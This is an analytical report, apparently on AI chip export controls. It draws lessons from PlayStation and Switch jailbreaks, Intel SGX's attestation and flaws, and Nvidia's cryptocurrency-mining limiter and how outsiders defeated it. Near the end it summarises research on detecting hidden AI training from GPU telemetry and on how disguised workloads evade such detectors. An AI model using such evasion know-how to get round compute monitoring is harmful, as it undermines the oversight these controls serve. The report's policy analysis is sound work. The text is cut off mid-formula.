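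Sony released four PS5 security updates between 21 October and 3 December, according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026). Sony told players they needed the third update to play *Grand Theft Auto 6*, which came out that week. By early December, the known methods of hacking the console reportedly worked only on older firmware. Sony had also paid a hacker $50,000 for reporting a vulnerability in September. Desirable new games help Sony get its fixes installed, because owners who refuse an update may be unable to play those games.

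Hackers partly broke the Switch 2's security in October. Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, reported that owners could modify games but not run copied ones. The original Switch's security was broken three months sooner after its launch, so the title's "record time" is wrong. Nintendo apparently fixed the flaw in its next update, according to Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*.

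*Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that the developer had help from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, Hawking (2026) suspected that AI also had a role in the PlayStation failures. If AI makes flaws easier to find, the next console may not resist hacking for as long as the Xbox One did, though its maker can use the same tools to find flaws first.

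### Whether delay is worth paying for

Critics of copy protection point out that copies of popular films and games usually appear soon after release, and that one good copy can supply everybody. Honest buyers put up with updates, region codes and incompatible televisions. Rights holders reply that they never expected perfect protection, and that delay and deterrence are worth paying for. According to CDRinfo, the AACS licensor planned from the start to update its keys every 18 months, which suggests it expected some to leak.

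The best evidence on delay comes from Denuvo, a software lock that publishers add to PC games. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games sold on Steam between 2014 and 2022. Some locks failed within days and others lasted for months. In a passage quoted by TweakTown, Volckmann explains that he used the apparent randomness of this timing to estimate what the failures cost.

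Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reported that a copy protection failure in the first week reduced a game's revenue by about 20%, and a failure after six weeks by about 5%. After twelve weeks, a failure made almost no difference because most games earned little by then. heise's *Games* reported that Volckmann concluded publishers could remove the protection at that point with minimal losses. Expensive or well-reviewed games did not lose their protection faster than others, which supports his assumption that the timing of failures was largely random.

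Volckmann had no sales figures for these estimates, so he inferred sales from user reviews and player counts. All the games he compared had Denuvo, so he could not measure how many customers it had put off. Even so, the study gives rights holders good evidence that a temporary control can pay for itself.

Controls on AI chips would have to delay circumvention for much longer than copy protection on games has to, because a game earns most of its money in about three months, while an AI chip remains useful for several years. But an unlocked chip cannot be copied as a film can. A smuggler who unlocks one chip gains only that chip's computing power and has to repeat the work on every other chip. This limit would weaken if a single piece of software could unlock them all.

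### The ban on circumvention and its exemptions

The DMCA gives all these systems legal support. It made selling circumvention tools openly risky, and it also discouraged people from reporting faults. In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had found a serious weakness in HDCP but would not publish his results, because he feared being prosecuted or sued when he visited the United States. Other researchers published similar findings later that year. Intel's original version of HDCP stayed in use, and its master key became public in 2010.

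The Act contains permanent exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but many researchers considered them too narrow to rely on. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also adopt temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. The current set took effect on 28 October 2024 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). It includes good-faith security research, but the list of devices that owners may jailbreak does not include game consoles (Chauvet and Bates, 2024, *Final Rule Issued in the U.S. Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201*). The exemptions cover circumvention but do not lift the separate ban on distributing tools, so a researcher may be free to test a device but not to share the software used to do it.

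In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office refused a proposed exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies that control online AI services, rather than from the ban on circumvention. The representative of AACS was the first opponent called at the hearing (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concluded that researchers who test AI for security are protected, but those who circumvent encryption for other good-faith research probably are not.

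The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office said it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew enough opposition to require a full review (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters of the security research exemption had asked for renewal again, as they must every three years.

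It is uncertain whether the ban would protect a control on AI chips. In 2004 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a rival maker's garage-door remotes, because their use had no connection to copyright infringement. Another appeals court ruled in 2010 that no such connection is required. A limit on computing power does not protect a film or game, although the chip's firmware is copyrighted. Even if the ban applied, American courts would have little power over a smuggler's customer in China.

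## Intel SGX: why it was withdrawn from PCs and kept in servers

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the enclave that PCs needed for Ultra HD Blu-ray, in 2015. It removed SGX from PC processors beginning with the 11th and 12th Core generations in 2020 and 2021, but added it to its main line of Xeon server processors at about the same time. This contradicts the common account that researchers broke SGX and Intel then abandoned it. Intel later offered a newer technology, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), alongside SGX in servers, and in October 2026 it announced that it would end SGX there as well.

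### An enclave closed to the machine's owner

Whoever controls a computer's operating system can normally read anything in its memory. With SGX, a developer puts the sensitive part of a program in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor keeps encrypted and lets only the enclave's own code access. The operating system still starts the program and can shut it down at any time, but it should not be able to read or alter what is in the enclave. Intel's own position, at least by 2025, was narrower than that of a trade article, ITPro's *Intel SGX in the real world*, which said that "even someone who has access to the hardware" could not read the data.

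Attestation lets a distant person rely on the enclave. The messaging app Signal, for example, tells users which of their contacts also have the app. It did not want to collect people's address books to do this, so in 2017 it began comparing the phone numbers inside an SGX enclave. The process works roughly like this:

1. Signal publishes the enclave's source code, so that anyone can inspect it and calculate its fingerprint.
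2. When a server starts the enclave, the processor measures the code and records the fingerprint.
3. A user's phone asks for proof. The server returns a signed report that contains the fingerprint and a public key whose private half stays in the enclave.
4. The phone checks that the signature leads back to Intel and that the fingerprint matches the published code.
5. The phone encrypts the contacts' numbers so that only the enclave can read them, and the enclave replies with the matches.

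With a TPM, a remote party has to recognise a long list of software that the computer loads at startup. SGX measures only the enclave, so Signal's app has to check just one fingerprint, whatever operating system the server runs.

### Intel's role as key holder

Step 4 depends on Intel because the chain of signatures in each report ends at a root certificate that Intel owns, according to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a product that analyses confidential data.

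In the early years, Intel also decided which enclaves could run, and the PC's owner had no say. A small Intel program, the launch enclave, checked each new enclave's developer against a list of those Intel had approved. Getting on the list required a commercial agreement with Intel, and developers who weren't on it could run enclaves only in a test mode without real protection.

Intel also checked whether the reports were valid, through an online service that every recipient had to use. The signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), let Intel confirm that a machine was genuine without learning which processor had signed the report. But every service that used SGX depended on Intel's server being available.

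Large customers wanted to run these checks themselves, so Intel released open-source software that it says lets a company build an attestation service on its own premises. Another feature, Flexible Launch Control, let a machine's operator decide who approves enclaves. Linux developers accepted SGX into the kernel in early 2021 only with this feature, and Intel later deleted the launch enclave and the approval list from its development kit.

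According to Intel, its 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors, released in 2021, support only the newer type of attestation. Intel closed its original attestation service on 2 April 2025, explaining that many of the products that relied on it were by then past their support dates and that the company preferred to focus on newer ones.

| Task | Original arrangement | Later arrangement |
|---|---|---|
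| Certify that a processor is genuine | Intel | Intel |
| Decide which enclaves may run | Intel | The machine's operator |
| Check attestation reports | Intel's online service | The customer or another company |
| Publish which versions are up to date | Intel | Intel |

Intel no longer runs the routine attestation checks for SGX, but it still controls the root of trust. Customers who run their own attestation service get the certificates, revocation lists and patch information from Intel. A government that ran its own checks on Nvidia's AI chips would likewise depend on Nvidia's certificates.

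### Who used SGX

SGX reached home users mainly through Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K disc format. The disc licence required player software to protect the video with hardware. In October 2021, a forum moderator for CyberLink, which makes the disc player PowerDVD, wrote that SGX was the only such method available. Probably few buyers wanted SGX for its own sake, since its purpose on these PCs was to protect the film from them.

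Cloud customers had a better reason to want SGX. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider normally has to trust the provider's staff and systems with its data. Intel's *Reduce the Attack Surface Around Your Data to Unlock New Opportunities* is aimed at organisations that consider this too risky and offers them a way to use the cloud "while staying in control of their data". The industry calls such services confidential computing. *Rising to the Challenge*, by Intel vice president Anil Rao, names Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, IBM Cloud and OVH as providers that offered it with SGX. Rao also describes how the University of California, San Francisco used an SGX service to test medical AI algorithms on patient data from several organisations. The data stayed private, and the enclave also protected the developer's AI model.

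Some blockchain networks adopted SGX because strangers run their computers. Secret Network and MobileCoin, for example, use enclaves to process payments without showing their contents to the machines' owners. Phala, another network, pays "miners" who contribute processors. In a thread on its forum titled *Intel SGX & 11th gen CPUs*, a user named Lister asked what the network planned now that Intel had "ditched" SGX. Another user replied that only consumer processors had lost it.

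Rao calls SGX the most widely deployed enclave technology but gives no count. Even the number of processors sold would be a poor measure of use, since many PCs came with SGX switched off in the firmware and most owners had no program that needed it.

### What happened to disc owners

Intel dates the end of SGX support on PCs to the 11th-generation Core processors. Many people learned of it only in January 2022, after the 12th generation was on sale, when news sites reported the word "deprecated" in Intel's data sheets. According to Ghacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-ray playback on PCs* (2022), people could still watch Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a games console or a separate player. Intel said that ordinary Blu-ray discs continued to work on new PCs.

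People who had bought 4K discs could not play them on newer, faster PCs. CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advised customers to keep their 7th- to 10th-generation processors and to check before every update of Windows or Intel's drivers that it would not remove SGX support. This gave owners a reason to postpone updates, including ones that might have fixed security flaws.

The advice was also inconsistent. CyberLink recommended 10th-generation processors, but Dell's *PowerDVD unable to play UHD-BD video* relayed Intel's recommendation not to use SGX on Comet Lake, a 10th-generation line. Dell told affected customers that the failure was "the software working as designed". In November 2023 CyberLink ended 4K disc playback in PowerDVD 20, 21, 22 and 365, so keeping an old processor was no longer enough for people with current versions of those programs.

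The loss caused little commercial trouble because few PCs still had a disc drive, as What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* pointed out. But it exposed a weakness in the licence, which let the disc licensor require protected hardware in every player but not make Intel keep producing it. A law requiring a particular security feature in AI chips would bind the chipmaker directly, but it would have to specify how long the chipmaker must support the feature after the sale.

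### Servers, and the move to TDX

As Intel withdrew SGX from PCs, it gave server customers a much more capable version. An enclave on an early PC processor had to fit into about 128 megabytes of protected memory. The 2021 Xeons allowed up to 512 gigabytes per processor, enough for large databases. Rao wrote that Xeon platforms were "full steam ahead" with SGX, and Intel said in a support article that it had no plans to deprecate SGX on Xeon Scalable processors.

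SGX was still awkward for cloud customers because developers had to split each program into protected and unprotected parts or run it on special supporting software. TDX, which reached Intel's servers in 2023, protects an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. Cloud providers rent out many virtual machines on each physical server, and customers can move an existing one into TDX with few changes. But the protected area then contains a whole operating system, which has many more places for a fault than a small SGX enclave.

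Intel announced on 9 October 2026 that it would retire SGX and named TDX as the successor (Benchmark.pl's *Intel mówi "dość". Ta technologia przechodzi na emeryturę*, 2026). TDX protects whole virtual machines, an approach Intel's rival AMD had chosen years earlier. The coming Xeons code-named Diamond Rapids will be the last processors with SGX, and Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s (Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). In June, Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) had still advertised "market leading" SGX and TDX on a new server chip.

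Intel said it made the change to suit the way people use the cloud. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets it as an implicit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. That interpretation is consistent with the practical advantages of TDX. Server customers will have several years to move, much more warning than disc owners got.

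### The research record

In August 2018, three years after the first SGX processors went on sale, two teams of researchers disclosed a flaw that exposed the contents of enclaves and the keys that signed attestation reports. The loss of a signing key was especially serious because EPID reports were anonymous, so a remote party could not easily tell a report signed with a stolen key from one signed by an uncompromised machine. Intel updated the processors' microcode, their lowest-level firmware, and issued new attestation keys.

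Researchers and Intel have reported many more flaws since then. The table gives a selection.

| Year | Guarantee affected | Access needed | Intel's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Secrecy of enclaves and attestation keys | Software on the same computer | Microcode updates and new attestation keys |
| 2019 | Correctness of an enclave's calculations | Administrator's control of the computer | Firmware update; attestation flags machines without the safe setting |
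| 2020 | Secrecy and correctness of enclaves | Software on the same computer | Guidance and tools for developers to rebuild their programs |
| 2022 | Secrecy of enclaves | Administrator's control of the computer | Microcode update and renewed attestation |
| 2023 | Secrecy of data in the processor, including enclaves | Software on the same computer | Microcode update |
| 2025 | Availability of an SGX machine | Local user account | Microcode update |
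| 2025 | Isolation of SGX and TDX on Xeon 6 | Privileged local access | Microcode update |
| 2026 | Secrecy of an SGX key on older, low-cost chips | Physical access | Said the tested machines lacked updates and recommended settings |
| 2026 | Secrecy of TDX virtual machines | Control of the cloud host | Referred developers to existing software precautions |
| 2026 | Isolation and secrecy of TDX on Xeon 6 | Privileged access | Microcode updates |

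The flaws vary widely in seriousness. The first 2025 entry let an ordinary user interrupt a machine's service but not read anything, and Intel rated it medium. Intel (2025) rated the second high. The key on older chips, which a researcher reported in March 2026, belonged to the Gemini Lake processor family. Intel (2026) concluded that the researcher's work extended research it had already addressed, some of it from 2017.

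TDX has also needed repairs. In April 2026 researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google reported that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from protected virtual machines. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), developers can prevent this by following the company's security guidance, which leaves part of the work to the customer. Four months later Intel repaired two other TDX flaws, one high-severity (Intel 2026) and one medium-severity (Intel 2026).

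Academic researchers also reported in 2025 that physical access to a server's memory could undermine enclaves from several vendors (Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*). Intel and AMD treat such access as outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is supposed to resist. Intel maintains that position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

Attestation can also fail its users even when the processors have no flaws. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on how programs combine attestation with an encrypted internet connection. A user could verify a genuine enclave and still send data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none fully solved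 the problem. The affected products included Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. The protocol mainly verifies which software is running rather than where the server is.

### The work of restoring trust

To respond to a serious flaw, Intel has to repair the processor and let remote parties know which machines have the repair. It calls this process a TCB recovery, after the "trusted computing base", all the components on which an enclave's security depends. Intel writes new microcode, computer makers include it in their firmware updates, and operators install those updates. Intel then changes its published data so that attestation identifies machines without the update as out of date.

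If Intel immediately withdrew good status from machines without the update, services might have to turn away a large share of their users. Intel therefore describes grace periods in which people can install the update first. During these periods, machines with a publicly known flaw continue to pass.

In 2022, researchers reported that they had obtained a master key protecting Secret Network's private transactions. At the time, machines without that summer's fixes could still pass attestation. The key could have revealed past transactions as well as new ones. The network's developers temporarily stopped new machines from joining and tightened the requirements. This could protect future transactions but could not restore the secrecy of old ones that had already been copied.

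An update does not always restore a clean attestation report. Some fully updated machines still receive a warning if their operators leave on hyper-threading, which lets one processor core work on two tasks at once. These operators must choose between speed and a better report. Some other flaws require the enclave's developer to change the program, and Intel's attestation data cannot show whether the developer has done so.

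Intel also eventually stops servicing old processors, and its *Platform Security Guidance* warns that the company may not evaluate whether new flaws affect them. AI chips could have the same problem, because a chip that is too old for a leading laboratory may still be valuable to a buyer who cannot legally get a newer one.

### Why Intel withdrew it from PCs

In Intel's public explanation, Rao wrote that the company had moved away from SGX on PCs "to focus on purpose-built security technologies" that suited its PC partners and the ways people use PCs. *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022), by the security firm HardenedVault, gives Intel's official reason as "market reasons". Neither account mentions security failures or maintenance costs, so any claim that they contributed to the withdrawal is inference.

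Many of the flaws found in SGX on PCs also affected servers, where customers had more to lose, yet Intel expanded SGX there. This weakens the most common explanation for the removal from PCs. What Hi-Fi?, for example, attributed it to the discovery of several vulnerabilities. The timing fits, since SGX disappeared from PCs after three years of bad news, but Intel would hardly have sold it to banks and hospitals for another five years if it had considered the design beyond repair.

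The flaws more plausibly contributed to the withdrawal by making SGX expensive to maintain on PCs. A cloud company can update thousands of identical servers on a schedule, but PCs come from many manufacturers, which may be slow to release firmware, and PC owners may never install it. Intel could not end this work by leaving SGX out of new models. In 2022 it was still preparing an SGX recovery that covered 10th- and 11th-generation desktop processors. Intel has not published the cost of this work.

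Low demand is the best-supported reason Intel withdrew SGX from PCs. By 2021 its only well-known consumer use was playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, which most new PCs had no drive for, while cloud providers were building paid services on the server version. With so few PC users, even moderate maintenance costs were hard to justify. If millions of PC owners had depended on SGX, Intel would probably have kept paying to fix it, as TPM makers did after their own failures.

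### Willing customers and unwilling owners

In confidential computing, the cloud provider owns the machine but wants the protection to work, because it sells that protection and a failure would drive customers away. It guards its buildings, and it would have to hide any tampering from its own employees and auditors. The enclave mainly has to stop dishonest employees and hackers who have got into the provider's systems. If attestation shows a problem, the customer can keep the data elsewhere. Under these conditions, Intel and AMD can reasonably exclude physical attacks from their threat models, because locks, guards and contracts deal with much of that risk.

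A smuggler with a controlled AI chip is in nearly the opposite position, because the chip is in the smuggler's own building and nobody there will report tampering. Export controls ordinarily have to work against an owner with physical access to the chip. A maker that excludes physical access from its product's protections has therefore not promised to resist the main adversary. O'Gara and colleagues want mechanisms for AI chips that could withstand even states, which is much more than Intel offers with SGX or TDX. Whether protection extends to physical access by the owner is also a question for the confidential computing that Nvidia already sells on its GPUs.

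Some owners of SGX machines also had reason to defeat its protections. Some PC users wanted to copy films, and SGX.Fail, the paper that examined Secret Network, also reported a failure in PowerDVD's disc protection. Blockchain miners had mixed incentives, because they earned money by keeping their machines in good standing, but some could have profited from reading other people's transactions.

The Xbox One resisted hostile owners for much longer than SGX did, but Microsoft controlled the entire console and its online service. Intel sold a component that other companies built into thousands of different machines. Nvidia's position is closer to Intel's, although Nvidia designs some complete systems.

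Many foreign buyers of AI chips would have incentives somewhere between those of a cloud provider and those of a smuggler. A company that rents out GPUs and hopes to buy more next year has good reason to keep an accurate reporting system running. Its interests could change if a restricted customer offered enough money for the chips, or if the company no longer expected Nvidia to supply it. A control that depends on the owner's cooperation would be weakest in these cases, which are the ones where a regulator would most need it.

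## Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a graphics card that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It later put the same limit on most of its new gaming cards. This is the only widely deployed case of a GPU maker restricting what buyers could compute. Nvidia partly disabled the limit by accident within three weeks, and outside companies gradually removed the rest. Nvidia dropped it in October 2022, after Ethereum stopped using mining.

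### The shortage and Nvidia's response

Ethereum paid people to help keep its records secure. Their computers competed to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error, and each attempt meant calculating a number called a hash. A computer with a higher hash rate made more attempts per second and, on average, earned more. Graphics cards were very good at calculating hashes. In early 2021 an RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card, could earn about $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, which left few in the shops for gamers.

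Nvidia announced its response on 18 February 2021 in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The RTX 3060, which went on sale a week later for $329, came with drivers (the software through which a computer uses the card) that detected Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%. Nvidia also introduced a separate line for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), which had no display outputs.

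Halving the hash rate made mining less attractive but did not make it unprofitable. A miner's daily profit is roughly

profit = hash rate × income per unit of hash rate − electricity

*NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) estimates that an RTX 3060 mining at full speed made about $5 a day. At that rate, it would pay back its list price in about 66 days. At half speed, it would make at most $2.50 a day, and payback would take more than four months. Some miners would still have accepted that, although shortages often pushed prices well above the list price, which made payback slower.

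Nvidia also had commercial reasons to keep miners away from gaming cards. After an earlier boom ended in 2018, miners sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt sales of new ones. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that mining cards could not return to the gaming market in the same way and that Nvidia could charge more for them.

For the same reasons, miners had little cause to prefer the mining cards. The fastest CMP calculated 86 million hashes per second (MH/s) using 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 gaming card reached 98 MH/s using 224 watts and had resale value. Smith and Cutress nevertheless expected the mining cards to be the more successful half of the plan, because miners were buying almost anything they could get.

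That demand was brief. CMP sales were $155 million in the first quarter of fiscal 2022, and Nvidia forecast $400 million for the second in its *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call*. *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* reports sales of $550 million for the year, including $105 million in the third quarter and $24 million in the fourth. That leaves about $266 million for the second quarter, a third less than the forecast. Mining cards brought in about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that year.

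### How a card can recognise mining

A control of this kind can't read the owner's purpose from a program, so it has to recognise the targeted work by its behaviour, such as how it uses memory, and slow only that work. The detector will interfere with legitimate programs if it is too strict and miss targeted ones if it is too lenient.

Ethereum mining was easy to target because it looked quite different from games and most other computing. Its speed depended mainly on the card's memory, which it read almost entirely at random. Smith had not seen the limiter affect any other program.

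A reader commenting on Smith and Cutress's article thought Nvidia was in effect building an antivirus program into its drivers, and would sooner or later slow some software that wasn't mining. Another replied that cryptocurrencies are much harder to change than viruses, because changing the algorithm splits the currency in two. Miners could rewrite their software, but it still had to perform the same computation unless they switched from Ethereum to another currency. Many other currencies could be mined at full speed.

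Besides recognizing mining, the card had to reject software without the limit. Nvidia first said that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". It later told PC Gamer (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*) that it believed end users could not remove the limiter, because the driver, the chip and the firmware checked one another. Smith and Cutress compared this to DRM and doubted that it would last long against people with so much money at stake.

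### An accidental release, and a repair for new cards

Nvidia itself caused the limiter's first failure in March 2021, when it gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limit. Notebookcheck reported that the RTX 3060's hash rate rose from about 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

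By then many people had copies. The driver carried Nvidia's signature and had no expiry date, so existing cards would keep accepting it. The damage was limited because some of the driver's other checks still worked, and because it was for Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux.

In May, Nvidia began shipping revised RTX 3060 cards whose firmware refused older drivers. It also extended the mining limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, said the change did not affect cards people had already bought. The RTX 3090 also stayed at full speed, because its high price made it less popular with miners. Ethereum miners had just had their best month to date, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021), so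 they had already bought a great many of the most popular cards before Nvidia limited those models.

### How outsiders restored the speed

Makers of mining software then recovered the lost speed in stages. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported a partial recovery in August. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced on Twitter that it had fully unlocked some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* reported a speed of almost 100 MH/s for an RTX 3080. The limiter on the two newest models lasted slightly longer, until the release described in TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

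| Date | Who changed the speed | Cards affected | Ethereum mining speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia | RTX 3060 | About 50% of full speed |
| March 2021 | Nvidia, by accident | RTX 3060, on Windows | 45–50 MH/s, up from about 25 |
| May 2021 | Nvidia | New RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 | About 50% |
| August 2021 | Outside software | Cards with the limit | 68–70% |
| 7 May 2022 | Outside software | All but the two newest limited models | 100% |
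| 19 May 2022 | Outside software | The two newest models | 90% |
| October 2022 | Nvidia | RTX 30 series | 100% |

The repaired limit therefore held at its intended strength for about three months and retained some effect for about a year.

### The theft of Nvidia's data

On 23 February 2022, Nvidia discovered that intruders had broken into its network. It confirmed that they had taken employees' login details and some confidential information, according to FOX Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. The hacking group Lapsus$ said it had over a terabyte of Nvidia's data. A US government review later described Lapsus$ as a loosely organised group that included teenagers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lapsus$ Hackers’ Corporate Exploits Draw US Cyber Board Scrutiny* (2023).

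Lapsus$ at first promised to "forget about" a large folder of hardware files if Nvidia removed the mining limit. On 1 March it demanded instead that Nvidia make its drivers open source, and threatened to publish the chip files if the company had not decided by 4 March. *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (Web3 Is Going Just Great, 2022) records both demands. The group also claimed to be selling a way around the limit, according to Sims's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*. Nvidia kept the limit. NiceHash released its full unlock about ten weeks after the theft but did not explain how it worked, so it is unclear whether the stolen files helped anyone defeat the limiter.

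Other parts of the theft were more serious. KitGuru's *cyber attackers leak nvidia employee credentials* reported that the leak included login details for 71,355 accounts and two certificates Nvidia had used to sign software. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers. An expiry date gives little protection if devices don't enforce it when they check signatures. *Nvidia Hacked*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, warned that publishing the hardware files would be "a national security disaster".

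### The end of Ethereum mining

Ethereum stopped needing mining on 15 September 2022, when it switched to a system in which people secure its records by depositing some of the currency. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without the limit and did not mention the change in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) called this a last attempt to clear unsold stock.

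PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) disagreed, because few miners were left to sell to. PC Gamer tested the driver on an RTX 3080 Ti with Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that people could still mine, and the hash rate rose from 75 to 103 MH/s. At that month's energy prices, the card would have needed about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even.

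### Whether it helped gamers

Nvidia hoped the limiter would get more cards to gamers at better prices. By the beginning of 2022, nearly all the desktop gaming cards it shipped from that generation had the limiter, and card prices were falling steadily. The falling prices are consistent with the limiter having worked, but cryptocurrencies were also losing value at the time, which would have reduced miners' demand anyway.

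TechPowerUp concluded that the limiter had failed, and that prices came down only because of the cryptocurrency crash and Ethereum's switch. The crash is a plausible cause. The switch came more than eight months after prices had started to fall, so it can explain only the later part of the decline, unless miners stopped buying because they expected it.

Nvidia could not measure the effect either. In its CFO commentary, it reported "limited visibility" into how much mining contributed to demand for its GPUs. A better test would compare the prices of the same model with and without the limit, since miners would presumably have paid more for the unrestricted version. Even a large price difference would not show how many more cards reached gamers, because miners could also buy used cards, the RTX 3090, or cards from Nvidia's rival AMD.

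The limiter probably reduced what miners would pay for a new card, especially between May and August 2021. But it could not increase the supply of cards, and miners still competed with gamers for them as long as mining at half speed was profitable.

### What carries over to AI chips

Researchers have since shown that software can also recognise AI training from a chip's behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used routine readings, such as power draw and temperature, from nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads that it had not seen before.

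These readings pass through software that the chip's operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 with an external probe. They separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Attempts to disguise training as inference reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) similarly argued that miners who disguise their work lose hash rate and therefore profit. A detector can thus make a forbidden job slower or less profitable even when it fails to catch it.

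False alarms are a bigger problem for AI chips than they were for gaming cards. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on the work an operator had declared, then used it to flag anything that looked different. It found all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. An inspector could wait for repeated alarms before acting, but a chip that automatically slowed itself at each one would be hard to sell.

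AI developers also have much more freedom than miners had. Every Ethereum miner had to perform the same computation, whereas a developer can reorganise training in many ways and still get a useful model. Training and inference may become harder to tell apart, because reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through practice, has the model produce a lot of output during training. Slowing a workload appears easier than recognising it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) reports cutting the speed of some AI calculations by up to 80% in simulations, but leaves detection to others.

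The driver Nvidia released by accident and the Lapsus$ theft are relevant to any control that relies on signed software. A chip that checks only for a valid signature will accept any software its maker has signed, including software released by mistake. The maker's signing keys and design files are also worth stealing, and a control on AI chips would attract intelligence services with far more resources than Lapsus$ had.

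In other respects the mining limiter is a weak guide for AI chips. It applied to cheap consumer cards sold worldwide, whereas CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends controls mainly for the specialised chips in data centres, which are fewer and easier to inspect. No government had required the limiter or made it illegal to mine on a gaming card, so NiceHash could advertise its unlock openly. An American company that offered the same service for smuggled AI chips would take a serious legal risk.

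Nvidia's motives would also be different under an export control. It limited mining because it expected to gain, and it could drop the limit when it no longer did. An export control could require it to restrict customers it would prefer to serve. In its 2025 statement against kill switches, Nvidia defended optional software features that the user controls. Buyers of the "Lite Hash Rate" cards knew about the mining limit from the label, but Nvidia gave them no way to turn it off.

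## Location checks on AI chips: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

A location check only has to establish roughly where a chip is, which is easier than recognising what it is computing, as Nvidia's mining limiter had to do. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to require location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. Nvidia had argued in 2025 that built-in controls would repeat the mistakes of the Clipper chip, but on 30 November 2026 it announced that it would make its own location tool compulsory for some foreign customers.

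### How timing a signal limits where a chip can be

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the sender is nearby. In location verification by timing, a trusted server at a known place asks the chip to sign a random number, as in any attestation, and times the reply. The maximum distance between them is

d_max = v × t / 2

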